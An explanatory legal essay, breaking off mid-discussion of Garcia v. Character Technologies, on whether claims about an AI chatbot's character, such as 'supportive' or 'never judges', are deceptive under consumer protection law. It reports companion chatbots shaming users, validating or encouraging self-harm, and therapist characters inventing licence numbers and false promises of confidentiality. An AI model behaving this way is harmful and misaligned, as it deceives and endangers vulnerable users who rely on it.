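# When descriptions of an AI's character count as deceptive claims under consumer protection law

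## The law of deceptive claims and the descriptions it is applied to

Consumer protection law forbids sellers from misleading consumers. In the United States, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Every state has a similar statute, and the European Union has a comparable directive. Regulators and courts developed these rules in cases about products such as mouthwash, tyres and encyclopedias. Lawyers now apply them to chatbots, which their makers describe in words mostly used for people, such as "supportive", "caring", "honest" and "non-judgmental".

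Some users' experiences with companion apps, chatbot products sold as a friend, partner or confidant, differ from what such apps' descriptions offer. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five popular companion apps, including Paradot, whose store description offered to "provide support, companionship, solace". In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with AI companions. One woman's companion, on a different platform, Character.AI, seemed a gentleman at first, but later sent messages such as "You look like an idiot" and threatened suicide when she wanted to break up. (A user had based the character on a figure in a book who had a mental illness, so some of this behaviour may have been part of the role.) Other participants had companions that took their side in everything.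 *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of user reviews of the companion app Replika, counted 39 reviews, 4.9% of its sample, from people who had wanted a platonic friend or a therapist and got sexual advances or other inappropriate behaviour. Sixteen volunteers and a set of reviews can show that these experiences happen, but not how common they are.

"Supportive" and "non-judgmental" are character claims, which are express or implied statements about how an AI system is disposed to behave. A capability claim is about what the system can do, such as "drafts contracts", or the "infinite" memory that Rauh and colleagues found among the misleading claims made for companion characters. A result claim is about what happens to the user, such as "cures loneliness", or Replika's promise of improved mental well-being. These categories overlap. Paradot described its paid companion as "smarter,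 more emotionally aware", which is partly a capability claim and partly a character claim, and "safe" can describe both how a chatbot behaves and how its users end up. The distinction still matters because the three kinds of claim fail in different ways. A buyer can try out a contract-drafting tool in an afternoon, but a character claim covers every conversation the buyer will ever have with the system, including those months later when the buyer is distressed.

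In a hypothetical case, a company sells a companion app, Larkspur, for ten dollars a month. Its store listing reads "a safe, supportive friend who never judges". Most subscribers get warm replies. But when one subscriber, Dana, writes that she has started drinking again, the reply calls her weak and says her family must be tired of her. Nobody at the company wrote that reply or wanted it sent.

### Why a chatbot's behaviour is hard to promise

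The writers of a scripted game character can read all its lines before launch. Larkspur has no script. Its developer trains a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece according to probabilities learned from a very large body of writing, and then trains it further on examples of good replies. This makes kind replies likely without making unkind ones impossible, and small probabilities add up over a long friendship. Say that one reply in 10,000 is a shaming one and that a subscriber gets 50 replies a day. In a year she gets 18,250 replies, and the chance that at least one of them shames her is about 84%. (The rates are made up, and the sum treats replies as independent of each other, which real ones aren't.)

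A chatbot's replies depend on what came before them in the conversation. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested companion apps in conversations at different stages of a user's crisis. Replies that shamed or stigmatised the user fell from 1.40 instances per trial at the stage of harmful thoughts to 0.34 at the planning stage, while replies that validated harmful beliefs rose from 1.91 to 2.73. In 170 of the 240 planning-stage trials, at least one reply glorified harm, pushed the user towards it or supplied a method. The apps therefore became less judgemental as they became less safe. If a company advertises that its app is "safe" and "never judges", training that helps make one claim true may well make the other false.

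*Stereotypically Yours* (2026) cites earlier work finding that unsafe replies on AI character platforms vary with the character's demographics. Rauh and colleagues call their findings a snapshot of November 2025 because companies constantly update the features and underlying models. A sentence in a store listing can therefore become false as the product changes, even if nobody edits it.

### Deception

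Section 5, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2018), outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" and leaves "deceptive" undefined. The working definition comes from a letter, the policy statement on deception that the FTC (1983) sent to a congressional committee over the dissent of two commissioners. It has three elements:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
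2. The consumer in question is one acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the seller aims at a particular group, the test is a reasonable member of that group.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material, which means that it is likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct.

For example, the label on Listerine mouthwash put the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" immediately before a line that mentioned colds and sore throats. The FTC held that the two together conveyed that Listerine could prevent or cure colds, which was false, so the label made an implied misleading representation. A reasonable shopper could well read the label that way, and whether a remedy works on colds matters to somebody buying it for colds.

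Larkspur's slogan is an express representation, so nobody has to argue about whether the company made one. The FTC asks whether a statement is likely to mislead and doesn't need proof that it misled anyone, so a case could go ahead without Dana, though she would help. The second element gives the company some protection. A seller isn't liable for the misreadings of a few misguided people, such as those who think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, an example the FTC's letter quotes from an old decision. But a reading can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it. In the FTC's view, a material practice that misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is deceptive, and a seller whose words carry two reasonable meanings is liable if one is false. If Larkspur's advertising targets lonely people, the test is how a reasonable lonely person would understand the slogan.

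Materiality seems easy to establish for a companion app. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, as are claims about safety or a product's central characteristics, and kindness is most of what a companion app has to sell. The company would do better to argue that "supportive" is puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on, or that it had substantiation, meaning adequate evidence for what it advertised.

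### Unfairness

Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices, even when they involve no false statement. The FTC set out its approach to unfairness in a letter to two senators in 1980, and Congress wrote the core of it into the statute in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. One of the letter's examples is a furnace company whose servicemen dismantled customers' home furnaces and then refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy parts or services. The owners lost money and had no good way to avoid it once their furnaces were dismantled, and it's hard to think of anyone the practice benefited apart from the company.

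The unfairness test suits some chatbot failures much better than others. Substantial injury usually means financial loss, though unwarranted risks to health and safety can count. Emotional harm ordinarily does not, but a footnote leaves room for extreme cases with a clearly demonstrated tangible injury, citing the ban on debt collectors' harassing late-night calls. One cruel reply to Dana therefore makes a weak unfairness case, while an app that regularly gives users in crisis a method of harming themselves makes a far stronger one. Deception law does not require a separate showing of this kind of injury. The FTC treats injury and materiality in deception cases as "different names for the same concept", because a consumer who would have chosen differently had she known the truth has already been injured. A broken promise about temperament, which may cause much more emotional than financial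 harm, therefore fits more naturally under deception.

### Intent, and who can sue

Even if Larkspur's makers believed the slogan, that is no defence in most places. Common-law fraud required the plaintiff to prove an intent to deceive, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that modern federal and state consumer statutes do not. Carter (2018), in *Consumer Protection in the States*, a survey for the National Consumer Law Center, found exceptions in three states (Colorado, Nevada and Wyoming), where the attorney general could act only on proof that the business acted knowingly or intentionally. Those findings date from March 2018, and legislatures amend these statutes fairly often.

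A seller's knowledge can still matter. If the seller knew or should have known that a claim was false, the FTC presumes that the claim was material. Some of the civil penalties in Section 5 also apply only to a company that knew, or in some cases should have known, that its conduct was unlawful.

The FTC is one of three kinds of plaintiff that can bring these cases. It may issue a complaint when it has reason to believe that a company is breaking Section 5 and that a proceeding would serve the public interest. After a hearing it can order the company to stop, and a company that violates a final order owes a penalty for each violation. *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026), a law firm's summary of a Senate hearing that year, reports that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the FTC was not a "general AI regulator" without authority from Congress. On that account, its role was limited to enforcing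 existing statutes against fraud, misrepresentation and harms to children. Even this limited role covers false claims about an AI's character, because they are misrepresentations.

State attorneys general are the second kind of enforcer. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) reports that every state has a statute like the federal one, as do Washington, D.C., and three territories (Guam, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands). These statutes typically let the attorney general seek an injunction, civil penalties and restitution.

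The federal Act gives Dana no right to sue. Nearly all the state statutes do (Puerto Rico's is the exception), but Carter found large gaps in that right. Seven states required consumers to show that the practice affected the public at large, which an advertised slogan probably does. The bigger obstacle for a case like Dana's is that 21 states did not allow suits over intangible injuries, such as an invasion of privacy. Her humiliation alone would probably not be enough to sue in those states, though her ten dollars a month might be.

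European law has a similar standard. In *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, Dickinson (2026) compares the American reasonable consumer with the "average consumer" of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that the directive also protects people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity.

### Product liability and data protection

Two other bodies of law often turn up in disputes over the same apps, and it is easy to run them together with deception.

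Product liability covers defects and the injuries they cause. If Dana were physically harmed after a run of such replies, she could argue that a defect in the app caused the harm, even if the company had never advertised. She would need an actual injury and a court willing to apply tort law, the law of civil wrongs, to a chatbot. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) calls that application uncertain. A deception case requires neither such an injury nor the use of tort law. It depends on what the seller conveyed to buyers, and it makes little difference whether the product was a furnace, a service or software.

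Deleting the slogan would therefore help Larkspur's makers a lot in a deception case but almost not at all in a product liability case. They could still face a deception claim because, on the FTC's reasoning, a company that sells a product implies that it will do the job people buy it for. A companion app whose replies regularly demeaned its users would have trouble living up to that implied claim.

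Data protection law governs how a company handles personal information, including what it collects, on what legal ground, and with whom it shares it. Whether Larkspur's makers process Dana's messages lawfully is a separate question from whether they describe the app's temperament accurately. Both kinds of law can apply when a company makes a claim about data. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) advises messaging services against unqualified claims of end-to-end encryption, which means that only the sender and recipient can read a message, if a third party uses the content for AI by default. A service that ignored this advice could face a deception case over its advertising, whether or not the processing itself complied with data protection law.

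## Advertisements, store listings and published behaviour documents as claims

Larkspur's slogan appears in a store listing near the subscription button, so the company clearly wrote it to sell something to consumers. AI companies also describe their systems where nothing is on sale, including in pages for parents, test results, safety policies, executive interviews and long documents about how they want their models to act. A court has to decide whether the company made each of these statements in trade and directed it to consumers. If not, ordinary deception law may not apply, even if the statement is false.

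### From the advertisement to the interview

An advertisement meets both conditions almost by definition, even when the product is free. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, cites a campaign that promoted ChatGPT as able to help run a 2,000-acre farm. Many people use ChatGPT without paying, but Florida's statute covers offering a service "whether by sale, rental, or otherwise", and the attorney general also argues that users give their data in exchange.

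A store listing is an advertisement that the buyer reads while choosing a product. The only real complication is who made the statement. If Larkspur's makers license their language model from a larger developer, they alone are responsible for the slogan, and the larger developer hasn't promised Dana anything.

A page for parents may list no price, and its readers may never use the product themselves. But they decide whether their children use it, and a parent who allows an app because its maker described it as safe has made the kind of choice that deception law protects. The attorney general opens the Florida complaint with OpenAI's page on parental controls and replies "Not so" to its claims.

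Interviews and other public remarks are harder to classify, because executives talk about many things besides their products. The same complaint's examples of marketing include a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was like having a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". That sounds like a sales pitch wherever Altman says it. The attorney general also quotes Altman telling a TED audience that developers learn to build safe systems by releasing them while the stakes are low. A court would have more trouble treating this opinion about how to develop a technology as an offer to consumers.

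### *Kasky v. Nike*

The best-known decision on corporate statements outside conventional advertising came from a lawsuit against Nike. From 1996, news reports alleged that workers in the Asian factories that made Nike's products were abused, poorly paid and exposed to toxic chemicals. Nike replied in press releases, letters to newspapers and a letter to university presidents and athletic directors. Among other things, it said the workers earned on average double the local minimum wage. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued on behalf of the public, alleging that such statements were false and that Nike had made them to protect its sales. Two lower courts dismissed the case because they considered Nike's replies noncommercial speech, which gets the strongest constitutional protection.

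In *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), the California Supreme Court let a suit against Nike proceed by a vote of four to three. The majority classed Nike's statements as commercial speech because Nike was a seller addressing its customers and was making factual claims about its own operations to promote sales. The classification matters because a state may ban false or misleading commercial speech outright, whereas a law that restricts other speech because of its content must usually pass the strictest constitutional test.

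The court also defined a commercial audience to include reporters who are likely to repeat the message to buyers, so a press interview can qualify.

*Kasky* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The court had to assume that Kasky's allegations were true, and no court decided whether Nike's statements were false. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding it, and the parties then settled. The ruling therefore binds only California's courts. In 2004, California's voters barred suits by people who, like Kasky, had lost no money.

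Critics thought the ruling was wrong as well as narrow. FindLaw's *California's "Creeping Commercial Speech"* argues that governments may regulate commercial speech only because of its link to commercial transactions, and that Nike's defence of its labour practices was part of a public controversy. According to *Commercial Speech and the First Amendment in the 21st Century* (2008), the California court replaced the US Supreme Court's established tests with its own. Courts in other states might well agree with the critics.

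Still, an AI company's account of its own testing closely resembles Nike's account of its factories, because both describe operations that customers care about and can't inspect. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about secure test environments and monitoring. It relies on the Unfair Competition Law, as Kasky did. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

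### Behaviour documents

A behaviour document is a developer's published description of how it wants its model to act. Examples include OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. No court appears to have ruled on whether such a document is a representation to consumers, but the three parts of the *Kasky* test give some idea of how a court might rule.

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to the models they describe, so they are plainly commercial speakers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec's primary audience as human and lists users among its readers. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say they wrote *Claude's Constitution* "with Claude as its primary audience". That probably gives Anthropic only limited protection against a deception claim, because the company put the text on its public website and summarised it in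 a blog post, and the preface warns human readers that the document may read strangely.

Commercial purpose is the weakest part of the case. Neither document asks anyone to buy anything, and long stretches of the constitution discuss what kind of entity an AI should be, which looks much more like public debate than selling. But Nike's letters didn't ask anyone to buy anything either, one of the goals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm", and Askell and colleagues call Claude "central to Anthropic's commercial success". Florida's attorney general uses the Spec cautiously. The complaint cites it as a reason the Florida court has jurisdiction over OpenAI's nonprofit parent, but doesn't include it in the list of deceptive representations.

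The documents also cover fewer products than a reader might assume. OpenAI makes some commitments only for its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, and encourages but does not require outside developers to follow them. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline, general-access models, and businesses that build on Claude can give it a custom persona. If Larkspur ran on either company's model, Dana would find it hard to hold that company to its behaviour document over what Larkspur's character wrote to her.

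Even a court that accepted a behaviour document as a statement to consumers couldn't treat the whole text as a single claim, because its sentences serve different purposes and different facts would make them false. The OpenAI quotations below come from the October 2025 version of the Spec.

| Kind of sentence | OpenAI | Askell and colleagues | What would make it false or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
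| Fact about the company's practice | "We are training our models to align to the principles" | "its content directly shapes Claude's behavior" | The company trains for something else, or ignores the document |
| Aim | "we aim to maximize users' autonomy" | "we want Claude to be exceptionally helpful while also being honest" | The company doesn't have the aim, or does nothing to pursue it |
| Commitment | "We further commit to upholding these additional principles" | "We will be open" about gaps between behaviour and intentions | The company never meant to keep it, or its practice already breaks it |
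| Admission | "Our production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" | "Claude's behavior might not always reflect the constitution's ideals" | The company knows of a far larger gap than the wording suggests |

Most of the Spec's main text fits none of these rows because it consists of instructions to the model, which can't be true or false. But publishing an instruction conveys that the company really gives it. OpenAI also asserts that the public version, though it may leave out details, is "fully consistent with our intended model behavior". That statement would be false if the company secretly trained its models on rules that contradicted the published ones, regardless of how ChatGPT behaved.

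Anthropic comes closest to a flat description of its model when it calls the constitution a "foundational document that both expresses and shapes who Claude is", a phrase quoted by Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. "Expresses" suggests that Claude already has the character the document sets out. A reasonable reader who had also seen the admission in the preface would probably take the text as an ideal that Anthropic has partly achieved, but a reader who had seen only the phrase might not.

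### When an aim implies a fact

"Claude is honest" and "we want Claude to be honest" require different evidence to refute. Enough transcripts of Claude lying would refute the first claim, but they would be weak evidence against the second, since people often fail at things they sincerely attempt. To refute the second, a plaintiff would need internal company records showing, for example, what the company rewarded in training, which tests it ran and what its staff did about bad results.

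OpenAI relies on this difference. It describes the Spec as "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today", and gives four reasons why they don't:

- Training may lag behind changes to the Spec.
- It can teach unwanted behaviour by accident.
- It can't cover every situation that users will create.
- A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then act differently somewhere new.

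All four would apply to Larkspur as well, but the "never" in its slogan leaves no room for any of them.

An aim still has some factual content. In its 1983 letter on deception, the FTC noted that a seller can be liable for an opinion if the seller doesn't honestly hold it, if the seller misrepresents the basis for it, or if people reasonably take it as an implied statement of fact. The same reasoning applies to aims. Somebody who reads "we aim to make our companion non-judgmental" will assume that the company trains the chatbot to be that way, tests it and fixes it when it fails. If Larkspur's makers had published that sentence but never tested any replies for shaming, it would mislead buyers, even if the founders disliked judgemental chatbots.

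The FTC has reasoned similarly about privacy policies. Companies wrote these as notices rather than advertisements, and few customers read them, but the agency has treated them as promises since the late 1990s. In 1998 it charged GeoCities, a service that hosted personal websites, with passing members' personal information to marketers, contrary to what it had told members. GeoCities could easily have kept its promise because it controlled what it did with the data.

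A later case, against the drug maker Eli Lilly, is closer to the problem of an unpredictable chatbot. In 2001 an employee emailed the subscribers of a reminder service on Lilly's Prozac website, and the message showed all 669 addresses to every recipient. Lilly had written that it respected visitors' privacy and had security measures in place, but it hadn't promised that no employee would ever make a mistake. The FTC alleged that Lilly's statements implied appropriate precautions, and that Lilly had failed to take them because it hadn't properly trained or supervised the employee or tested the program that sent the email.

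The argument about the email program also applies to a language model. One bad reply wouldn't show that a developer broke its promise, but a failure to train and test the model for the behaviour the developer described might. But GeoCities and Lilly both settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory in either case.

OpenAI has published enough about its methods that some of its implied claims can be checked. It says it writes the Spec to describe behaviour "somewhere around 0-3 months ahead of the present", and includes only what the company already does or has "concrete near-term plans to implement". If a principle stayed in the Spec for two years while nobody at OpenAI planned to train for it, that description of the Spec would be false.

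The company also tests its models against the document. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures are good evidence that the company pursues its stated aims. They would be awkward for it if an advertisement promised that ChatGPT always follows the Spec. (The tests use a small number of representative scenarios, so 87% doesn't mean that 13% of ordinary replies break the rules.)

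A company's commitments about its own conduct are the most exposed to a deception claim. OpenAI has committed never to use system messages, the instructions it adds to a conversation behind the scenes, to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. Its commitments also cover its intention to optimise replies for users' benefit, rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. OpenAI could not blame a breach of these commitments on the unpredictability of its models, because people at the company decide what goes into a system message and what training rewards. If the company did the opposite of what it had published, the case would be much like the one against GeoCities.

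These texts also change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 update to the Spec that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A consumer who relied on the earlier version would have to base a claim on what OpenAI had published at the time.

### System cards, safety frameworks and SB 53

A system card is a report on a model's tests and known faults, which a developer usually publishes when it releases the model. Its statements tend to be more precise than an advertiser's, and easier to prove wrong. A safety framework sets out how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon. Few people choosing a companion app will have read either document. A plaintiff could point to *Kasky* and argue that journalists pass the contents of these documents on to buyers, but it would be hard to show that a sentence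 on page 60 of a system card was likely to affect anyone's decision to subscribe.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, avoids this difficulty for statements about catastrophic risk. It forbids frontier developers, companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing, from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, comply with it and not mislead anyone about their compliance. With each new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card can serve as that report.

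The ban doesn't require that the developer was selling anything or that a consumer heard the statement. A misleading answer in an interview or a misleading line in a system card could violate it. A developer might still raise the constitutional argument that divided the court in *Kasky*, since the statute covers speech that isn't clearly commercial.

SB 53 won't help Dana. It defines catastrophic risk as, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A false claim that an app is "supportive" falls far below that threshold. The law is also more lenient than ordinary deception law, because it exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A California Assembly committee analysis shows that legislators added this exemption by amendment and cut the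 maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Under the enacted text, in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), the penalty applies to each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law and its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was confident that it had complied.

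### Does liability reward silence?

SB 53 doesn't require anyone to publish a behaviour document. If courts treat statements in these documents as promises, a cautious lawyer will advise the next developer to publish less, or nothing. That developer might train its models less carefully than OpenAI or Anthropic and still face less legal risk, because it has given plaintiffs nothing to quote. The public would also lose useful information. OpenAI argues that a published target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature", and outsiders can hardly show that a model departs from its developer's intentions without knowing them.

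Nike raised a similar worry about corporate speech when it asked the US Supreme Court to review *Kasky*. It argued that businesses can't realistically state opinions without mentioning facts, and that California's law allowed suits against corporations but not against their accusers. An AI company could likewise complain that its critics can call its models dangerous without risk under consumer law, while its own reply could be used as evidence in a deception case.

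Companies can reduce their liability by wording their documents carefully. OpenAI and Anthropic already admit that their models may not behave perfectly, which gives them real protection against the charge that they promised otherwise. But careful wording can also make a document less useful. A specific commitment about system messages gives users much more information than "we value objectivity", and it is also much easier to sue over. If companies respond to liability by replacing specific commitments with vague ones, they will still publish these documents, but the documents will no longer be informative. That loss of information seems acceptable for statements about a company's own conduct, since the company can do what it wrote. It is harder to justify for detailed descriptions of how a model should behave, because no developer can yet guarantee that behaviour.

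Deception law covers half-truths, but it may not cover complete silence. A company that advertises its app as safe and leaves out what it knows about the app's replies to suicidal users can't defend itself by pointing out that every published word was accurate. In a 1984 decision about International Harvester tractors, whose fuel tanks could spray hot fuel when a driver loosened the cap, the FTC held that the company's failure to warn adequately was unfair but not deceptive. Buyers may have no particular belief about a subject that the seller never mentions, so silence doesn't necessarily mislead them. A developer that publishes no behaviour document has conveyed very little about how it trains its models, so a plaintiff would have to argue unfairness, which requires proof of substantial injury.

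Compulsory publication is the most promising answer. Under SB 53, a large developer can't escape liability by withdrawing its safety framework, because failing to publish one is a violation. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The good-faith exemption also lowers the risk of writing candidly about uncertain matters. The duty doesn't guarantee an informative document, because a developer can still write a vague framework and may redact trade secrets and security details.

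California could apply the same approach to companion apps by requiring their makers to publish how they train and test replies to users in distress, and by excusing honest, reasonable mistakes in what they publish. Larkspur's makers would then gain no legal advantage by saying less than their competitors.

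## What a chatbot says about itself

Larkspur's employees wrote its store listing, but the app also describes itself in conversation. Suppose Dana asks in her second week whether she can talk about her drinking, and the app replies, "Of course. This stays between us, and I'd never judge you." No employee wrote that reply, and Dana had already subscribed. The reply can still be material, because it might persuade her to confide in the app or to renew.

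Some of these statements are easy to check. Anyone can look up a therapist's licence number in a state's register, and a company's privacy policy will usually show whether "this stays between us" is true. "I'd never judge you" repeats the character claim in the slogan, and one shaming reply contradicts it. "I care about you" is much harder to check, because it isn't obvious what would make it false.

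### When the company answers for the words

A company is generally responsible for what its employees tell customers in the course of their work, even if it told them not to say it. In *Standard Distributors v. FTC* (1954), a federal appeals court held that a seller remained subject to the FTC Act despite its failed efforts to stop its sales agents' misrepresentations. A scripted message is a simpler case. If Larkspur's developers had typed "I'd never judge you" into a welcome message, it would be an advertisement, even though it appeared in a chat window.

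Nobody at the company chooses the words of a chatbot's reply, and a chatbot isn't an agent in the legal sense. But the company chose the model, wrote its instructions, put it in front of customers and earns money from the conversations. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The decision concerned negligence and doesn't bind American courts, but an American regulator would probably reject the airline's argument too.

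Characters written by other users are the difficult case. On Character.AI, a user can create a character by writing a name, a tagline, a description and a greeting, and the company's model then generates the character's replies. The character's claims about itself can therefore come from two sources. An anonymous user may have written the tagline "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy), while the model generated the licence number that appears ten messages later.

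Whether a statement misleads also depends on context. If Dana asks Larkspur to play a ship's doctor in a story, "I'm a doctor" misleads nobody because it is a line in the story. But if she stops the story to ask whether she is talking to a real doctor, a "yes" is a factual claim that could mislead her.

### The June 2025 complaint about therapist characters

The most detailed evidence on such statements comes from the Consumer Federation of America's *Complaint and Request for Investigation* (2025), which 21 other organisations joined. The groups sent it to the FTC and to every state's attorney general and mental health licensing boards. It concerned therapist characters on Character.AI and on Meta's AI Studio, a tool for making chatbots that people can message through Instagram. The groups tested the most popular therapy character on each platform and built one of their own on Character.AI.

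When asked about its licence numbers, Meta's character offered to share them directly or through a "secure link", which led to a page that didn't exist. It then supplied licence details for Washington DC, New York and Maryland, and soon afterwards for 33 more jurisdictions. Character.AI's "Therapist", which had logged over 46 million interactions, claimed two credentials but wouldn't give a licence number, falsely saying that a professional code of ethics forbade it.

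The best evidence of who wrote the false claims comes from the character that the groups built themselves. They had specified in its description that it was unlicensed. A tester wrote that she could use some help and "was glad to see you are a licensed therapist". The character replied that it was licensed in North Carolina and, when asked, gave the number 5255. The state's social work board had no licensee with that number. Since the groups had written the opposite, the claim must have come from the model. The tester's message encouraged the claim, because language models tend to agree with what a user has just said, but a person in distress might easily write the same thing.

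Both popular characters also promised confidentiality. Meta's character described the conversation as "Completely confidential" and compliant with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Character.AI's made an exception only for subpoenas and other legal process. But the groups read both privacy policies as allowing the companies to use conversations for product development and marketing.

Character.AI warned users on screen that the character was "not a real person or licensed professional". Meta warned only that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, which doesn't directly contradict a claim to hold a licence. However, Character.AI printed its warning in smaller text than the tagline about being a licensed therapist. Both warnings disappeared after the first few messages, and Character.AI left its warning out of the emails urging testers to come back.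 Whether a better notice would correct the false impression depends on what users take in.

The complaint's argument about terms of service is weak. The groups contend that the platforms acted deceptively by allowing characters that broke those terms, such as Character.AI's ban on submitting content that "seeks to provide medical, legal, financial or tax advice". The terms are mainly rules for users. A company that publishes them might imply that it makes some effort to enforce them, but it doesn't promise that nobody will break them.

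A few conversations can't show how often such claims occur or how many people believe them, but they do show that the problem was avoidable. The Consumer Federation of America found that ChatGPT, when tested, did not claim to be licensed or to offer confidentiality, and that Character.AI already blocked some characters, including Superman and Adolf Hitler.

### What regulators did next

Two months later, the attorney general of Texas opened an investigation into whether Meta and Character.AI had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including these two, to hand over information about their companion chatbots for a study, but it did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. Several states were already investigating Character.AI because of a wrongful death suit filed in 2024, and they identified "potential consumer protection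 and privacy violations", according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). No regulator appears to have won a ruling that a therapist character's statements were deceptive.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) alleges that Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, practised medicine without a licence. It does not rely on deception law. An investigator had opened a conversation with "Emilie", a character described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The character mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment, claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number.

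The state's Medical Practice Act allows an injunction without proof that the conduct injured anyone, which is a large advantage over a private deception suit. The Act wouldn't help with a chatbot's statement "I care about you", because saying that doesn't require a licence.

Other platforms had the same problem as Character.AI. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) reports that characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI also gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when the reporter asked for them. The reporter had sometimes written the description that made the character a doctor.

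Character Technologies entered bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with an offer from Disney to buy its assets for $20 million, according to Law360's *Meet The Attorneys Guiding Character.AI Through Ch. 11*. Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case asking for privacy and safety protections in any sale. They pointed out that the company held private conversations about users' mental health and relationships. A user whose therapist character had promised confidentiality is unlikely to have expected her messages to become an issue in a bankruptcy sale.

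### Is "I care about you" a false claim to be human?

Under a broader theory, a chatbot can mislead users without making any checkable false statement. On this view, "I", "I feel" and "I missed you" imply that someone is there to feel things, and a company that trains its product to write this way falsely claims that the product has human characteristics. Florida's attorney general bases one count of the complaint against OpenAI on this theory.

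The best argument for it starts with design. The lawsuit that prompted the states' investigation alleges that Character.AI's characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and displayed the moving dots that show a person is typing. These features don't make replies more informative, and their most obvious purpose is to make software seem like a person. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* calls the approach "designing for believability", meaning that the designers want users to suspend disbelief about whether a companion has emotions and desires.

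The usual reply to the argument that a chatbot deceives users by saying "I" is that they know they are talking to software. Product descriptions often include the word "AI", and people have long heard recorded voices say "I" without believing a person was on the line. A court that treated the pronoun itself as deceptive would have to find nearly every chatbot deceptive, including those that readily tell users what they are. This reply is good against the argument about pronouns but weaker against the argument about feelings.

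*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* reproduces a post by a Replika user who wrote, "I know this is an AI, a program", yet worried about what would happen to the companion if he could no longer talk to it. He added that "to me she's real and she seems to think she is as well". He knew Replika was software but seemed unsure whether it could be lonely, and being told again that it was software wouldn't have settled that.

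A plaintiff would do better to allege a false claim about feelings than a false claim to be human. But she would have to prove that the system has no feelings, and there is no agreed test for that. She could argue instead that the company had no evidence for the claim. Or she could interpret "I care about you" as a promise of attentive, considerate replies, which would make it an ordinary character claim that she could disprove with transcripts.

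### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia brought the leading case on these questions after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. He had been talking for months with Character.AI characters, mostly ones based on *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. Its *Order* (2025) took her allegations as true, as courts must at that stage, so it doesn't find that anyone deceived Sewell.

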